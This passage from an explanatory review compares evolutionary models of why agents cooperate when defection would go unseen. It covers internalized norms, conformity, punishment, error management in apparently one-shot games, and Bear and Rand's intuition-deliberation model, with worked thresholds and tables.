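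At a ratio of 3.25, calculators on their own eventually all defect. Each defection reduces the share that others receive, so they have less to lose if they are caught, and more of them defect. With 10% internalizers, the share remains large enough for calculators to cooperate about half the time. At 3.0, 10% is too few because the group could support only about 40% cooperation, and since that is less than a majority, the internalizers would stop cooperating too. At 4.0, calculators do nearly as well without internalizers.

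The simulations followed the same pattern. Internalizers made no significant difference at low ratios, where cooperation failed anyway, or at high ones, where it succeeded without them. They increased cooperation at ratios from about 3 to 3.5 in the naturalistic version and from 3.25 to 3.5 in the abstract one. In most of these cases, they at least doubled the cooperation in excess of what mistakes produce.

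The calculation also shows why internalizers remain a minority. At a ratio of 3.25, a calculator defects in the 49% of cases where it is least likely to be seen, and others catch it in only about a quarter of them. After subtracting the shares it loses, it earns about 0.25 more per round than an internalizer that always cooperates. The internalizers keep the group's benefits high, but the calculators gain more from those benefits than the internalizers do.

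### Polarizing groups, starting cooperation and prolonging it

Odouard and colleagues identify three effects of internalizers. All of them follow from the tendency to copy the majority.

Internalizers make groups more extreme because they cooperate even more where most members already cooperate and defect where most defect. Groups with many internalizers were therefore more often close to full cooperation or full defection, but they were no more cooperative on average than other groups, and slightly less so in the naturalistic version. The greater variation matters because competition can favor cooperative groups only if groups differ in how much they cooperate.

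These differences help cooperation to start. When nearly everyone defects, internalizers behave like calculators and have no disadvantage, so their numbers can grow by chance. Eventually, a group with many internalizers happens to have a cooperative majority, and the internalizers make it more cooperative still. The group then does well and spreads. In the naturalistic version, internalizers were disproportionately likely to start a rise in cooperation after an especially long or deep slump. Without internalizers, a randomly chosen moment of low cooperation had a 33% chance of belonging to a slump of more than 3,000 rounds, compared with 3% when they were present.

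This effect was much weaker in the abstract version. Odouard and colleagues suspect geography is the reason. On a grid, agents mix only with neighboring groups, so cooperative and uncooperative regions can coexist. In the abstract version, migrants can come from anywhere, so differences between groups fade sooner.

In both versions, internalizers prolonged cooperation once it had begun. In the abstract version, groups in which more than 20% were internalizers stayed above 50% cooperation from one measurement to the next 96% of the time, compared with 76% for other groups. Odouard and colleagues fitted a line predicting a group's cooperation from its level five rounds earlier. According to that line, a fully cooperative group would take 82 five-round steps to fall below 50% if it had many internalizers, but only eight if it had few.

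Success then reduces the number of internalizers. At high levels of cooperation, they become unconditional cooperators, and agents who defect when it is safe outcompete them. As their numbers fall, cooperation eventually declines, which removes their disadvantage and lets them recover. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3.0 in the abstract version, they reached about a third of the population but did little good, because they had internalized a norm of defection.

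The comparison between simulations with and without internalizers is strong evidence that internalizers raise cooperation in this model, since the researchers only replaced them with unconditional cooperators and changed nothing else. The evidence for the individual effects is weaker, because groups with many internalizers may have differed from other groups in other ways, and Odouard and colleagues offer some of their explanations as hypotheses.

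### Why the results differ

Two differences between the models seem especially important. In Gavrilets and Richerson's model, the group can punish every defector, and the norm comes from outside and always favors cooperation or punishment. In Odouard and colleagues' model, defectors often escape punishment, and internalizers adopt whatever the majority does.

Someone who holds a fixed norm to cooperate or punish loses payoff every round in a group of free riders, so the norm's followers survive only if it quickly changes how others behave. Reliable punishment does this, and punishers lose less payoff as more people comply. Odouard and colleagues note that Gavrilets and Richerson's internalizers stay at a fairly steady level once established.

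Copying the majority has the opposite pattern. A copier gives up little when cooperation is rare, because it defects like everyone else, and gives up a lot when cooperation is common. The number of copiers therefore rises and falls, and calculators can always take advantage of them when nobody is looking.

We can't tell how much each difference contributes, because the models also differ in what agents can internalize. In Odouard and colleagues' model, punishment is automatic and no agent gives up any payoff to impose it, so agents can't adopt a norm of punishing and vigilantes have no role. A cleaner test would use Gavrilets and Richerson's model and change only the chance that others notice a defection. The calculation for calculators above suggests that less reliable detection would lower the return from punishing, and that agents would need larger weights to keep cooperating unseen.

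Kido and Takezawa's simulations with conformity partly separate the effects. They kept detection perfect and gave agents another inherited weight, for doing what most of their group does. This weight stayed very low when it began near zero. In the simulations that assumed conformity had already evolved elsewhere, it started at about 0.3 on average.

With this head start, cooperation evolved under many more norms. About 60% of agents cooperated even when the norm placed no value on cooperating or punishing. When the norm gave cooperation a value of 1 and punishment a value of 0.5, more than 70% cooperated, compared with 3% without the head start.

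The populations ended up in one of two states. In one, conformity remained fairly strong, with an average weight of 0.43, and only about 10% of agents punished. In the other, conformity fell to 0.14 and about 48% punished. Societies with many punishers tended to cooperate more and were more stable. When Kido and Takezawa had cooperative groups from the simulations play another 40 rounds, cooperation based on conformity did not reliably last, because a chance fall in the number of cooperators gave everyone else a reason to stop cooperating.

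Many populations shifted from conformity to punishment. In one run, conformity had produced cooperative groups by the 300th generation. Cooperation fell to about 50% between the 1,000th and 2,000th generations, as groups with punishers began to appear. Punishment and the weight on the outside norm then rose together, and by about the 2,500th generation conformity had almost disappeared. Kido and Takezawa compare conformity to scaffolding because it creates differences between groups that give a norm of punishing the chance to spread.

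If agents start out selfish and indifferent to what others do, internalization depends on the norm being about punishing. If they already tend to conform, a norm of punishing is still the more dependable basis for cooperation, but not the only one.

The result depends on how behavior passes between generations. Kido and Takezawa assumed that each new generation begins with random behavior. When they had children start with their parents' behavior instead, conformity kept populations that had settled on defection from leaving it. The models also rely on groups staying distinct despite frequent migration. Odouard and colleagues chose a migration rate of about 50% to match hunter-gatherer societies, but Kido and Takezawa consider that rate higher than those observed in such societies. If Kido and Takezawa are right, real groups would differ more than the simulated ones, and competition between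 them would favor internalization more strongly.

The outside norm in these simulations can only encourage cooperation and punishment, which makes internalization look more beneficial than it may be. Real groups also teach norms that harm their members. *Modelling social norms*, a review by Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez (2024), describes models in which such norms persist because people conform, hide their disagreement or wrongly believe that everyone else approves. In a model by the economist George Akerlof, people follow a norm to protect their reputations, even though it makes them worse off and some of them don't believe in it. To an outside observer, the whole society would seem to have internalized the norm, although some members were only complying.

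## Cooperating because an encounter might be repeated

In the models so far, internalizers survived with the help of useful norms, punishers or competition between groups. *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) explains cooperation in apparently one-shot encounters without any of these. Its agents meet in pairs and can never be certain they won't meet again.

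*Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive* describes people who tip a waiter in a country they never plan to revisit. Nobody they know is watching, and the waiter can't repay them. Someone who tipped only out of calculation would keep the money if they were certain of all this, but might still tip if they were only fairly sure.

### Two mistakes and a threshold

In *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains...*, Delton and Krasnow (2014) imagine a tired traveler who refuses to share a cab with a stranger at the airport. At a job interview the next day, the traveler discovers that the stranger is the department chair. Sharing the cab with someone they never met again would also have been a mistake, but it would have done the traveler little harm.

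In the prisoner's dilemma, the cheap mistake is to cooperate in a one-shot game, which wastes c. The expensive mistake is to defect in a repeated game, which saves c once but can end a long series of profitable exchanges. Suppose that the partner starts by cooperating and then copies whatever the agent did in the previous round, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. Here b and c apply to each round, and n is the average number of rounds after the first if the game is repeated. Cooperating pays when

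(chance that the game is repeated) × n(b − c) > c

The threshold belief is therefore c/[n(b − c)]. Delton and colleagues derive a fuller version of this condition that also allows for partners who defect by mistake.

If b = 3, c = 1 and repeated games last five rounds on average, n is 4. Defecting in a repeated game forfeits 4 × 2 = 8, so the threshold is 1/8, or 12.5%. An agent that is 85% sure it will never see its partner again should still cooperate. If repeated games last ten rounds on average, the threshold falls to 1/18, or 5.6%. If they last only two rounds and b is less than 2, the threshold is above 100%, and an agent does better by defecting even when the game is certain to be repeated.

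Error management theory applies this reasoning to many kinds of decisions. When one mistake is much more harmful than another, selection favors making the less harmful one more often. For example, someone walking in a forest is better off mistaking a stick for a snake than a snake for a stick.

### What evolved in the simulations

Delton and colleagues simulated populations of 500 agents for 10,000 generations. In each generation, they paired the agents at random and assigned each pair to a one-shot or repeated game. Each agent saw a cue about its partner, a number drawn from one of two overlapping bell curves. This number tended to be higher when the game was repeated. The agent then either played tit-for-tat or defected in every round. Agents reproduced in proportion to their payoff plus a fixed baseline, and 5% of offspring had a small mutation.

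The researchers varied the share of one-shot games (10% to 90%), the average length of repeated games (2 to 100 rounds), the benefit of cooperation (1.5 to 10 times what the cooperator gives up) and the distance between the two bell curves (one to three standard deviations). They ran each of the 750 combinations four times.

In one set of simulations, agents formed the most accurate beliefs they could by combining the cue with the known frequency of one-shot games, using Bayes' rule, and believing whichever possibility was more likely. Only the probability of cooperating after concluding that the game was one-shot evolved. It started near zero, which is the best value if agents never misjudge the game. The following results are for b = 3, c = 1 and equal numbers of one-shot and repeated games; the threshold comes from the formula above.

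| Average rounds | Distance between curves | Chance of repetition when the agent believes "one-shot" | Threshold | Cooperation despite a one-shot belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 16% | 12.5% | 87% |
| 10 | 2 | 16% | 5.6% | 96% |
| 10 | 3 | 7% | 5.6% | 47% |

In all three cases, the probability of repetition is above the threshold, so cooperating is the better choice even though the agent believes the game is probably one-shot. In the last case, the probability is only just above the threshold, and cooperating gains little on average. Cooperation probably evolved to only 47% there because mutation and chance can easily offset such weak selection.

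In another set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but evolution could change how much evidence they needed to believe that a game was repeated. With similar payoffs and a distance of two standard deviations, they evolved to cooperate in about 60% of one-shot games and defect in only 1% of repeated ones. They became less accurate overall because they accepted many minor mistakes to avoid a few serious ones.

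The results also held when agents who meant to cooperate defected by accident 5% of the time and their partners never forgave them. Cooperation fell substantially only when 90% of games were one-shot. Delton and colleagues think even 10% one-shot games is probably about ten times too high for ancestral hunter-gatherers, who mostly dealt with people they would meet again.

### When the cue becomes more accurate

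A more accurate cue doesn't change the threshold belief, which depends only on payoffs and the length of repeated games, as long as partners reliably start by cooperating. It changes how often an agent's belief falls below the threshold. (Partners' mistakes do matter slightly. At the start of the simulations with five rounds and a distance of two, partners wrongly defected in 16% of repeated games, which raised the threshold to 14.9%. It fell toward 12.5% as cooperation spread.)

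The next table applies the threshold to an ideal agent that accounts for how strong the cue is, again with b = 3, c = 1 and half of all games repeated. The simulations covered only distances up to three.

| Distance between curves | Wrong beliefs | One-shot games in which the agent cooperates, 5 rounds | One-shot games in which the agent cooperates, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 93% | 99% |
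| 2 | 16% | 49% | 66% |
| 3 | 7% | 20% | 29% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 10% |

An agent with a poor cue to whether an encounter will be repeated cooperates with almost everyone. As the cue improves, the agent recognizes more one-shot games in which it can safely defect. With a perfect cue, it would never cooperate in a one-shot game.

Yet Delton and colleagues found that the cue's accuracy made little difference, explaining 1.1% of the variation in the first set of simulations and 0.5% in the second. In the first set, the chance that a repeated game continued for another round explained about 33%, and each additional standard deviation between the curves lowered cooperation by only about five percentage points.

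The small effect depends partly on the range of values simulated. When repeated games last 100 rounds and b is 10, the threshold is about 0.1%, so a cue that misleads agents in 7% of cases is still far too unreliable to justify defecting. Agents that act only on the more likely possibility would not gain from defecting unless the cue misled them in fewer than about one in 900 cases. The simulations show that cooperation survives moderate improvements in judgment when relationships are valuable, but not that it would survive nearly perfect judgment.

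### Is the cooperation unbiased and fragile?

Zimmermann and Efferson (2017) state their objection in their title, *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*. If reciprocity is unbiased, the agent that evolved chooses correctly given what it knows. For example, it cooperates when it sees a 16% chance of repetition and the threshold for cooperating is 12.5%. If the game turns out to be one-shot, cooperating looks like a mistake only afterward.

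*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) uses a bet to illustrate the same distinction between biased beliefs and biased behavior. Someone with a 1% chance of winning $10,000 and a 99% chance of losing $1 should take the bet even though they will probably lose, and they don't need a distorted belief to do so. *The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) had already criticized accounts of error management for being vague about what they meant by bias, so a supposed bias in thinking might be only a bias in behavior.

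This criticism fits the first set of simulations well, because those agents were designed to have accurate beliefs. In the second set, agents came to treat many one-shot games as repeated, but we can't tell from their behavior alone whether they held a distorted belief or were sensibly reluctant to take risks. If long relationships were no longer worth much, people who respond to present incentives should stop cooperating, whereas people with a bias that evolved under ancestral conditions might continue.

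Whether the result is fragile depends mostly on how forgiving the partners are. The simulated agents could choose only between a reciprocating strategy and permanent defection. McNally and Tanner objected that a hesitant agent might defect at first and cooperate later, and that a forgiving partner would still cooperate with it. In *Reply to McNally and Tanner* (2011), Delton and colleagues accept that this could weaken selection for cooperating at the start but argue that it would not reverse that selection.

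The threshold formula shows that this reply holds only under some conditions. In the five-round example, suppose partners are forgiving, so that a first defection loses one round of cooperation instead of four. The threshold then rises from 12.5% to 50%. If the loss is less than half a round, it is worth less than c, and defecting first is better even when the game is certain to be repeated.

Delton and Krasnow report that two of the four simulations in a 2014 paper by Zefferman reproduced their result. In the other two, which had a more complex mix of strategies, cooperation in one-shot games did not evolve. They respond that defecting was the best first move in those two simulations even in long relationships, so their model also predicts this outcome. This response defends the model's logic but narrows its conclusion, because cooperation then extends to one-shot encounters only where it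 is already the best way to begin a long relationship.

Odouard and colleagues question whether there would be enough reciprocators in the first place. They see no reason to assume a world of tit-for-tat players, since tit-for-tat is not evolutionarily stable. Delton and Krasnow say they never tried to explain how reciprocity originated. They assumed it, as leading supporters of cultural selection theories also do, and asked what else would evolve once it existed.

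That assumption now looks less secure. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, simulated pairs who could give each other any part of an endowment, with every gift doubled. Cooperation lasted only when the researchers restricted the possible strategies. Otherwise it broke down in stages:

1. Generous agents who responded to gifts with larger ones spread through the population.
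2. Once everyone was giving nearly the maximum, the exact way they responded hardly affected payoffs, so it drifted by chance.
3. The drift let in agents who gave more than they received from stingy partners but less than they received from generous ones.
4. Agents who always gave back less than they received then replaced them.

Raising the number of interactions from 100 to 1,000 or quadrupling gifts instead of doubling them had little or no effect. Cooperation within groups became much more reliable when groups also competed with one another. If these results apply to people, the explanation needs competition between groups after all, at least to maintain the reciprocity that makes one-shot cooperation worthwhile.

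Odouard and colleagues also point out that this kind of reciprocity breaks down quickly in larger groups. In a pair, an agent can stop helping a defector, but in a group it can't withdraw from a common project without also hurting those who cooperated. Suppose everyone stops cooperating if one member defects, and 90% of people start by cooperating. With the payoffs of the five-round example, the threshold for cooperating is 14% in a pair. In a group of eight, all seven others start by cooperating only 48% of the time, which raises the threshold to 26%. In a group of 20, the threshold is 93%.

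Reputation might solve this problem, because it lets others single out the defector. Delton and colleagues left it out of their simulations but expect it to strengthen the effect. They suggest that the same logic applies to judging whether anyone is watching, since wrongly assuming one is alone can be far more harmful than behaving well needlessly. However, this logic applies only in doubtful cases, and the calculators in Odouard and colleagues' model know exactly how likely others are to see them.

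### Is this internalization?

Selection favors these agents' cooperation because it benefits them on average, but that benefit may not be what motivates them. Delton and colleagues argue that evolution may have made people generous even when they see nothing to gain, because generosity usually benefited their ancestors.

The two sets of simulations produce different kinds of agents. Suppose an agent from each set receives overwhelming evidence that a game is one-shot. The agent from the second set compares the cue with its threshold and defects, like a cautious calculator. The agent from the first set responds only to its conclusion that the game is one-shot, however certain that conclusion is, so its probability of cooperating remains the one it inherited, say 96%. Like an internalizer, it keeps the norm even when breaking it would clearly benefit it.

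This resemblance comes partly from the agent's design. The agent treats a 49% chance of repetition the same as a 0.1% chance, so it can't evolve to defect only when the evidence is strong. An agent that could distinguish these cases would do better. With ten rounds and a distance of two, the ideal agent from the table earns about 0.10 more per encounter than one that always cooperates, whose average payoff is 11. The advantage is 0.29 at a distance of three and 0.50 with a perfect cue.

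An advantage of 0.10 is less than 1% of the payoff, so even a little effort spent reading the cue could cancel it. If reading the cue takes no effort, selection in this model favors an agent that calculates but rarely risks defecting. Bear and Rand's model includes the effort of deliberating.

The model also explains little about moral judgment. According to *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, people sometimes think that selfishness is wrong even when interactions are not repeated. A low threshold can explain why someone tips a waiter they will probably never see again, but not why they would feel guilty about leaving without tipping even if they were sure they would never see the waiter again.

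## Bear and Rand's model of intuition and deliberation

Working out whether it is safe to defect takes effort, and more at some times than at others. The psychologists Adam Bear and David Rand added this to the theory in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* (2016). In their model, evolution determines how agents act without thinking, how they act after thinking, and how much effort they are willing to put into thinking. If enough interactions have later consequences, the winning strategy is to cooperate by default but sometimes check whether one could get away with defecting.

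*When Deliberation Isn't Smart*, Bear and Rand's nontechnical account of the model, uses an office example. Helping a colleague meet a deadline can lead to a promotion if the boss is watching, but may earn nothing otherwise. An employee can stop to work out whether the boss is watching, or simply help.

### How the agents decide

The agents play the one-shot and repeated games from the first payoff table. If either player defects in a repeated game, both get nothing. A share p of the games are repeated. Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017) restate the model in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* and explain that "repeated" stands for any future consequence, including a damaged reputation or punishment.

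Before each decision, the agent learns how much effort deliberation would take this time. The amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to d. It is high when the agent is in a hurry or has something better to do, and low when it is idle. Each agent inherits a strategy with four parts:

- a deliberation threshold T, the highest cost it will pay to find out which kind of game it is in
- a probability of cooperating by intuition, which is the same in both games because intuition cannot tell them apart
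- a probability of cooperating after deliberation shows that the game is repeated
- a probability of cooperating after deliberation shows that the game is one-shot

An agent therefore deliberates in a fraction T/d of its interactions. Each deliberation takes an average effort of T/2, so the average effort per interaction is T²/(2d).

In the 2016 model, an agent that deliberates always identifies the type of game correctly, so it does best to cooperate in repeated games and defect in one-shot ones. The agent's intuitive response and its threshold for deliberating remain to be determined.

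### How much effort deliberation is worth

Consider an agent that cooperates by intuition. If the game is repeated, deliberating only confirms what it was going to do anyway. If the game is one-shot, deliberating saves it c. The agent can't know in advance which game it is in, so deliberating is worth c(1 − p) on average, and it should think whenever the effort is less than that:

T = c(1 − p)

The same answer comes from maximizing the agent's payoff. Compared with never thinking, a threshold of T gains

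(T/d) × c(1 − p) − T²/(2d)

per interaction. The first term is the fraction of interactions in which the agent thinks, multiplied by what it saves on average, and the second is the effort. The slope of this expression with respect to T is [c(1 − p) − T]/d, which is zero when T = c(1 − p). At that threshold, the net gain is c²(1 − p)²/(2d).

The partner's benefit b does not appear in the formula because deliberation can only save the agent the cost of cooperating. The maximum effort d doesn't appear either, but it affects how often the agent deliberates. With c = 1 and p = 0.6, the threshold is 0.4, so the agent deliberates in 40% of interactions if d is 1 and in 20% if d is 2. If d is 0.4 or less, it deliberates every time.

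### When cooperation is the better default

An agent could also defect by intuition and use deliberation to discover when it should cooperate. Suppose its partners always cooperate in repeated games. Each time it acts on intuition, it forgoes b − c if the game is repeated, for an average loss of p(b − c). An agent that cooperates by intuition loses c if the game is one-shot, for an average loss of (1 − p)c. The better default is the one that loses less, so cooperating is better when

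p(b − c) > (1 − p)c

which simplifies to p > c/b. Both agents can reduce their losses by thinking, but this doesn't change which of them is ahead. Above c/b, a population of *dual-process cooperators*, which cooperate by intuition and use deliberation to defect in one-shot games, is a strict Nash equilibrium. With b = 4 and c = 1, this requires p to be above 0.25.

The *intuitive defector*, which always defects and never deliberates, is an equilibrium at every value of p. In a population of intuitive defectors, a cooperator gains nothing in repeated games and loses c in one-shot games. Learning that a game is repeated doesn't help, because the partner will defect anyway.

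This is also why selection removes *dual-process defectors*, which defect by intuition and use deliberation to cooperate in repeated games. Deliberating benefits such an agent only if its partner is also deliberating. If its partners have a threshold of T′, they cooperate in a fraction T′/d of repeated games, so its own best threshold is p(b − c)T′/d. With b = 4, c = 1, d = 1 and p = 0.2, its best threshold is 60% of T′. If everyone starts with a threshold of 0.5, the best response is 0.3, the best response to that is 0.18, and so on toward zero. Bear and Rand call this a race to the bottom.

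When p is above one third, the same formula gives a best threshold higher than T′. The agents then deliberate more and more often until they do so every time. But dual-process cooperators earn more in such a population because they avoid the highest-cost deliberations and lose little by skipping them. At p = 0.6, they earn 0.18 more per interaction.

### Dual-process cooperators against intuitive defectors

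Since both strategies are equilibria when p is above 0.25, risk dominance indicates which one selection favors. In a population split evenly between the two, dual-process cooperators earn more if

p(b − c) − 2c(1 − p)(1 − T/d) − T²/d > 0

The first term is what they gain from one another in repeated games. The second reflects their cooperation in one-shot games, which costs them c and also helps the defectors they meet. The last is the effort of deliberating. With b = 4, c = 1, d = 1 and T = 1 − p, the condition becomes

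p² + 3p − 1 > 0

so p must be above about 0.303, compared with 0.4 for agents that always cooperate. The ability to defect after deliberating therefore helps cooperation to become established, because it limits what cooperators lose to defectors in one-shot games.

The following table shows the average payoffs at p = 0.6. An *intuitive cooperator* always cooperates and never thinks, so it behaves like an internalizer.

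| Agent | Against a dual-process cooperator | Against an intuitive cooperator | Against an intuitive defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-process cooperator | 2.44 | 3.08 | −0.32 |
| Intuitive cooperator | 2.36 | 3.00 | −0.40 |
| Intuitive defector | 0.96 | 1.60 | 0 |

Under the replicator equation, dual-process cooperators can take over a population of defectors from any starting share above 18%. Intuitive cooperators would need 22%.

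Bear and colleagues checked such predictions in simulated populations of 50 agents, which mostly copied successful agents but occasionally tried a random strategy. The 176 possible strategies covered every combination of always cooperating or always defecting in each situation and 11 levels of T. The strategies most common in the long run matched the risk-dominance calculations.

As p rises past 0.303, the favored threshold jumps from zero to about 0.7 and then gradually falls. Agents therefore deliberate most when p is just high enough for cooperation to beat defection. When p is lower, they defect even in repeated games where mutual cooperation would benefit both players, because they never deliberate and so don't recognize those games.

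### Selection keeps the override

T = c(1 − p) stays above zero as long as there are any one-shot games, so selection never quite turns the default with override into full internalization. The table shows how the dual-process cooperator behaves with b = 4, c = 1 and d = 1.

| Share of repeated games (p) | Threshold T | Cooperation in one-shot games | Defection across all games | Lead over an intuitive cooperator |
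|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 40% | 36% | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 16% | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 4% | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.25% | 0.00125 |

At p = 0.6, the agent deliberates in 40% of games and therefore cooperates in 60% of one-shot games. Because it deliberates only when doing so takes little effort, it does better than both the internalizer and the calculator.

In the office example, raising p means rewarding teamwork more often. When the share of unrewarded situations falls from 40% to 20%, defection falls from 16% to 4%. Employees have fewer opportunities to free-ride safely and are less likely to look for the ones that remain. Bear and Rand describe this as a spillover from situations where the organization rewards cooperation to those where it doesn't.

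As p rises, the dual-process cooperator's advantage over intuitive cooperators shrinks even faster than its deliberation does. With the population size (50) and strength of selection that Bear and colleagues used in their simulations, a single dual-process cooperator among 49 intuitive cooperators has about a 24% chance of eventually taking over the population at p = 0.6. At p = 0.95, its chance is 2.2%, barely above the 2% for a mutation with no effect on fitness. Full internalizers could therefore persist for a long time by chance in a small population where nearly all interactions have consequences, even though selection does not favor them.

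The result also depends on the assumption that deliberation sometimes takes almost no effort. Even an agent with a tiny threshold will deliberate occasionally, because the effort required will sometimes fall below that threshold. *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* also concluded that evolution never favors agents for which deliberation increases cooperation, but *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) shows that this conclusion depends on how the effort of deliberating is distributed.

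### When deliberation makes mistakes

In the 2017 extension, deliberation identifies the game correctly with probability y. Bear and colleagues suggest that it may fail because people lack the information they need, such as whether they will meet someone again. People may also get confused, or reason only to justify what they already wanted to do.

Mistakes reduce the value of deliberation in two ways. An agent that mistakes a one-shot game for a repeated one saves nothing by having thought about it. An agent that mistakes a repeated game for a one-shot one defects and loses b − c. If its partners always cooperate in repeated games, deliberation is worth

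y·c(1 − p) − (1 − y)·p(b − c)

With b = 4, c = 1 and y = 0.9, this is 0.9(1 − p) − 0.3p, or 0.9 − 1.2p. This value is negative when p is above 0.75, so thinking makes the agent worse off even when it takes no effort. T falls to zero, and the dual-process cooperator becomes an intuitive cooperator, which cooperates in every game.

Even where deliberation still pays, a few mistakes greatly reduce it. At p = 0.6, a drop in accuracy from 100% to 90% lowers the threshold from 0.4 to about 0.18, and cooperation in one-shot games rises from 60% to about 84%. (The formula gives exactly 0.18. The true threshold is slightly higher because partners also sometimes defect by mistake in repeated games, which leaves the agent with a little less to lose.)

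The agent stops deliberating once p reaches

y·c / [y·c + (1 − y)(b − c)]

| Accuracy of deliberation | p above which the agent never deliberates, b = 4 | p above which the agent never deliberates, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 100% | never stops | never stops |

As in the simple accounting of internalizers and calculators, unconditional cooperation loses its advantage as judgment improves. At p = 0.8, an agent whose deliberation is 90% accurate never defects because it never deliberates, while one with 99% accuracy defects in about 17% of one-shot games.

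This is the error-management logic that Delton and colleagues applied to encounters that look one-shot, except that Bear and Rand's agents can choose not to look, whereas the earlier model's agents always saw a cue.

The benefit b now matters too, because the higher it is, the more an agent loses by mistakenly defecting in a repeated game, and the less it should rely on deliberation. At p = 0.6 and 90% accuracy, deliberation is worth 0.18 when b = 4 and nothing when b = 7. Dual-process cooperators therefore cooperate more in one-shot games as b rises, even though the benefit they give there goes only to the other player. Bear and colleagues note that people in one-shot experiments also cooperate more when b is higher, which the version with perfect deliberation can't explain.

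It is less clear that an intuitive cooperator has internalized the norm. It behaves like an internalizer, but it never deliberates, so selection has no effect on what it would do if it deliberated. An internalizer would still cooperate if it learned, reliably and without any effort, that a game was one-shot. The model doesn't determine what an intuitive cooperator would do with that information, because its response has never affected its payoff.

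Bear and colleagues also treat accuracy as fixed, which they list among the model's limitations. If accuracy could evolve, unconditional cooperation might still persist for a while. At p = 0.8 and b = 4, deliberation becomes advantageous only when it is more than about 92% accurate. A mutation that raised accuracy from 90% to 91% would therefore not benefit an intuitive cooperator, who would still not deliberate. But a larger increase in accuracy, or better judgment that had evolved for some other purpose, would bring back deliberation's override of intuition.

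### When intuition can read the situation

Intuition can be sensitive to context. People quickly notice familiar cues, such as whether someone belongs to their own group. The 2017 version therefore also lets intuition distinguish the two games, though less accurately than deliberation. An agent has two intuitive responses, one for games that seem repeated and one for games that seem one-shot.

This makes a new strategy possible, the *dual-process attender*. Its intuition is to cooperate when the game seems repeated and to defect when the game seems one-shot. It deliberates to correct these first impressions, which can be wrong in either case.

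Acting on a cue can be worse than ignoring it, even though the cue contains some information and reading it takes no effort. Suppose that intuition is right 75% of the time, b = 4 and c = 1, and consider 100 interactions in which the agent doesn't deliberate and its partners cooperate in repeated games.

| | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot games that seem one-shot | 45 | 30 |
| Repeated games that seem one-shot | 10 | 15 |
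| Total saved by defecting in the one-shot games | 45 | 30 |
| Total forgone by defecting in the repeated games | 30 | 45 |

When a game seems one-shot, the agent should defect at p = 0.4 but cooperate at p = 0.6, even though at p = 0.6 the impression is right in two cases out of three. The break-even point is p = 0.5, calculated with the same formula as the point at which agents stop deliberating, but using the accuracy of intuition instead of the accuracy of deliberation.

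With 75% accurate intuition, error-free deliberation and d = 1, Bear and colleagues' conditions imply that selection favors intuitive defectors when p is below about 0.18, attenders when p is between about 0.18 and 0.54, and dual-process cooperators when p is higher. Selection still favors attenders slightly above p = 0.5 because they sometimes defect on one another in repeated games, so an agent that defects by mistake gives up less.

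Dual-process cooperators therefore act as if they can't read the cue, though they can. Bear and colleagues conclude that evolution can produce simple, inflexible intuitions because they work better, not only because more discriminating ones would be too hard to build. This modestly supports internalization, since a person who cooperates without noticing that nobody is watching may have a habit that selection favored over noticing. However, dual-process cooperators still use the threshold c(1 − p) for deliberating, so when thinking is easy enough, they find out that the game is one-shot and defect.

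Better intuition can also make agents deliberate more. Where p is low, agents with a poor sense of context defect by intuition and never deliberate, since their partners would defect anyway. Once intuition becomes accurate enough, partners start to cooperate in games that seem repeated, even without deliberating. Finding out whether a game really is repeated then becomes worthwhile, and selection favors attenders, which deliberate.

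Deliberation makes both kinds of cooperators defect more in one-shot games. In repeated games, it doesn't change what dual-process cooperators do, but it makes attenders more cooperative by correcting their mistaken defections. For example, someone might intuitively refuse to cooperate with a person who has an unfamiliar accent, then realize on reflection that they would both benefit from working together.

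Bear and colleagues expect to find attenders in many everyday settings, which are rich in cues, and dual-process cooperators in experiments where people interact anonymously by computer. They cite experiments in which deliberation reduced cooperation in one-shot games and had no effect in repeated ones. However, *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026) finds no simple match between intuition and generosity in the wider evidence.

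### Does the model leave out altruism?

The model's cooperators give up payoff in one-shot games only because they haven't stopped to think. Myrseth and Wollbrant object in *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation* that many people help others because they care about them. They cite empathy, the satisfaction people get from giving, and brain-imaging research that found more activity in reward-related areas when people chose to donate to charity. People also reward cooperation and punish norm violations when they have nothing to gain from it.

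Myrseth and Wollbrant make the usual selection argument against internalizers. An altruist cooperates even in one-shot games, where an agent that defects even occasionally earns more. Altruists therefore die out, and selfish agents could invade a population made up entirely of altruists. Myrseth and Wollbrant think altruists are a large share of real populations, so they conclude that a model in which altruists can't survive is unsuitable for deciding whether human cooperation is intuitive.

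Bear and Rand replied that their model is consistent with altruism and helps to explain how it evolved. This is reasonable if altruism means a feeling that prompts people to help. The model specifies only what agents do, so a dual-process cooperator's intuitive response could be sympathy or pleasure in giving. Selection would still favor that response because cooperation is usually the better choice.

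The answer works less well for someone who realizes that they have nothing to gain and helps anyway. This is the kind of altruism closest to internalization, and the model rules it out when deliberation is error-free. Once an agent knows that a game is one-shot, defecting always earns it c more, so selection drives its chance of cooperating after deliberation to zero. Errors in deliberation can lead to agents that always cooperate, but only because those agents stop deliberating. In an interview for Yale Scientific's *Cooperating to Understand Cooperation* (2017), Myrseth and Wollbrant restated the objection, saying that people often help because they feel it is the right thing to do. Bear pointed to newer versions of the model in which intuition and deliberation differ less sharply. Those versions are more psychologically realistic, but they still don't explain why an agent that deliberates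 and helps anyway would outcompete a selfish one.

The 2017 paper acknowledges a related gap in the model, where deliberation can reveal which game an agent is in but can't otherwise change the agent's beliefs to make it more cooperative. But people sometimes talk themselves into helping, for instance by thinking about how the other person would be affected.
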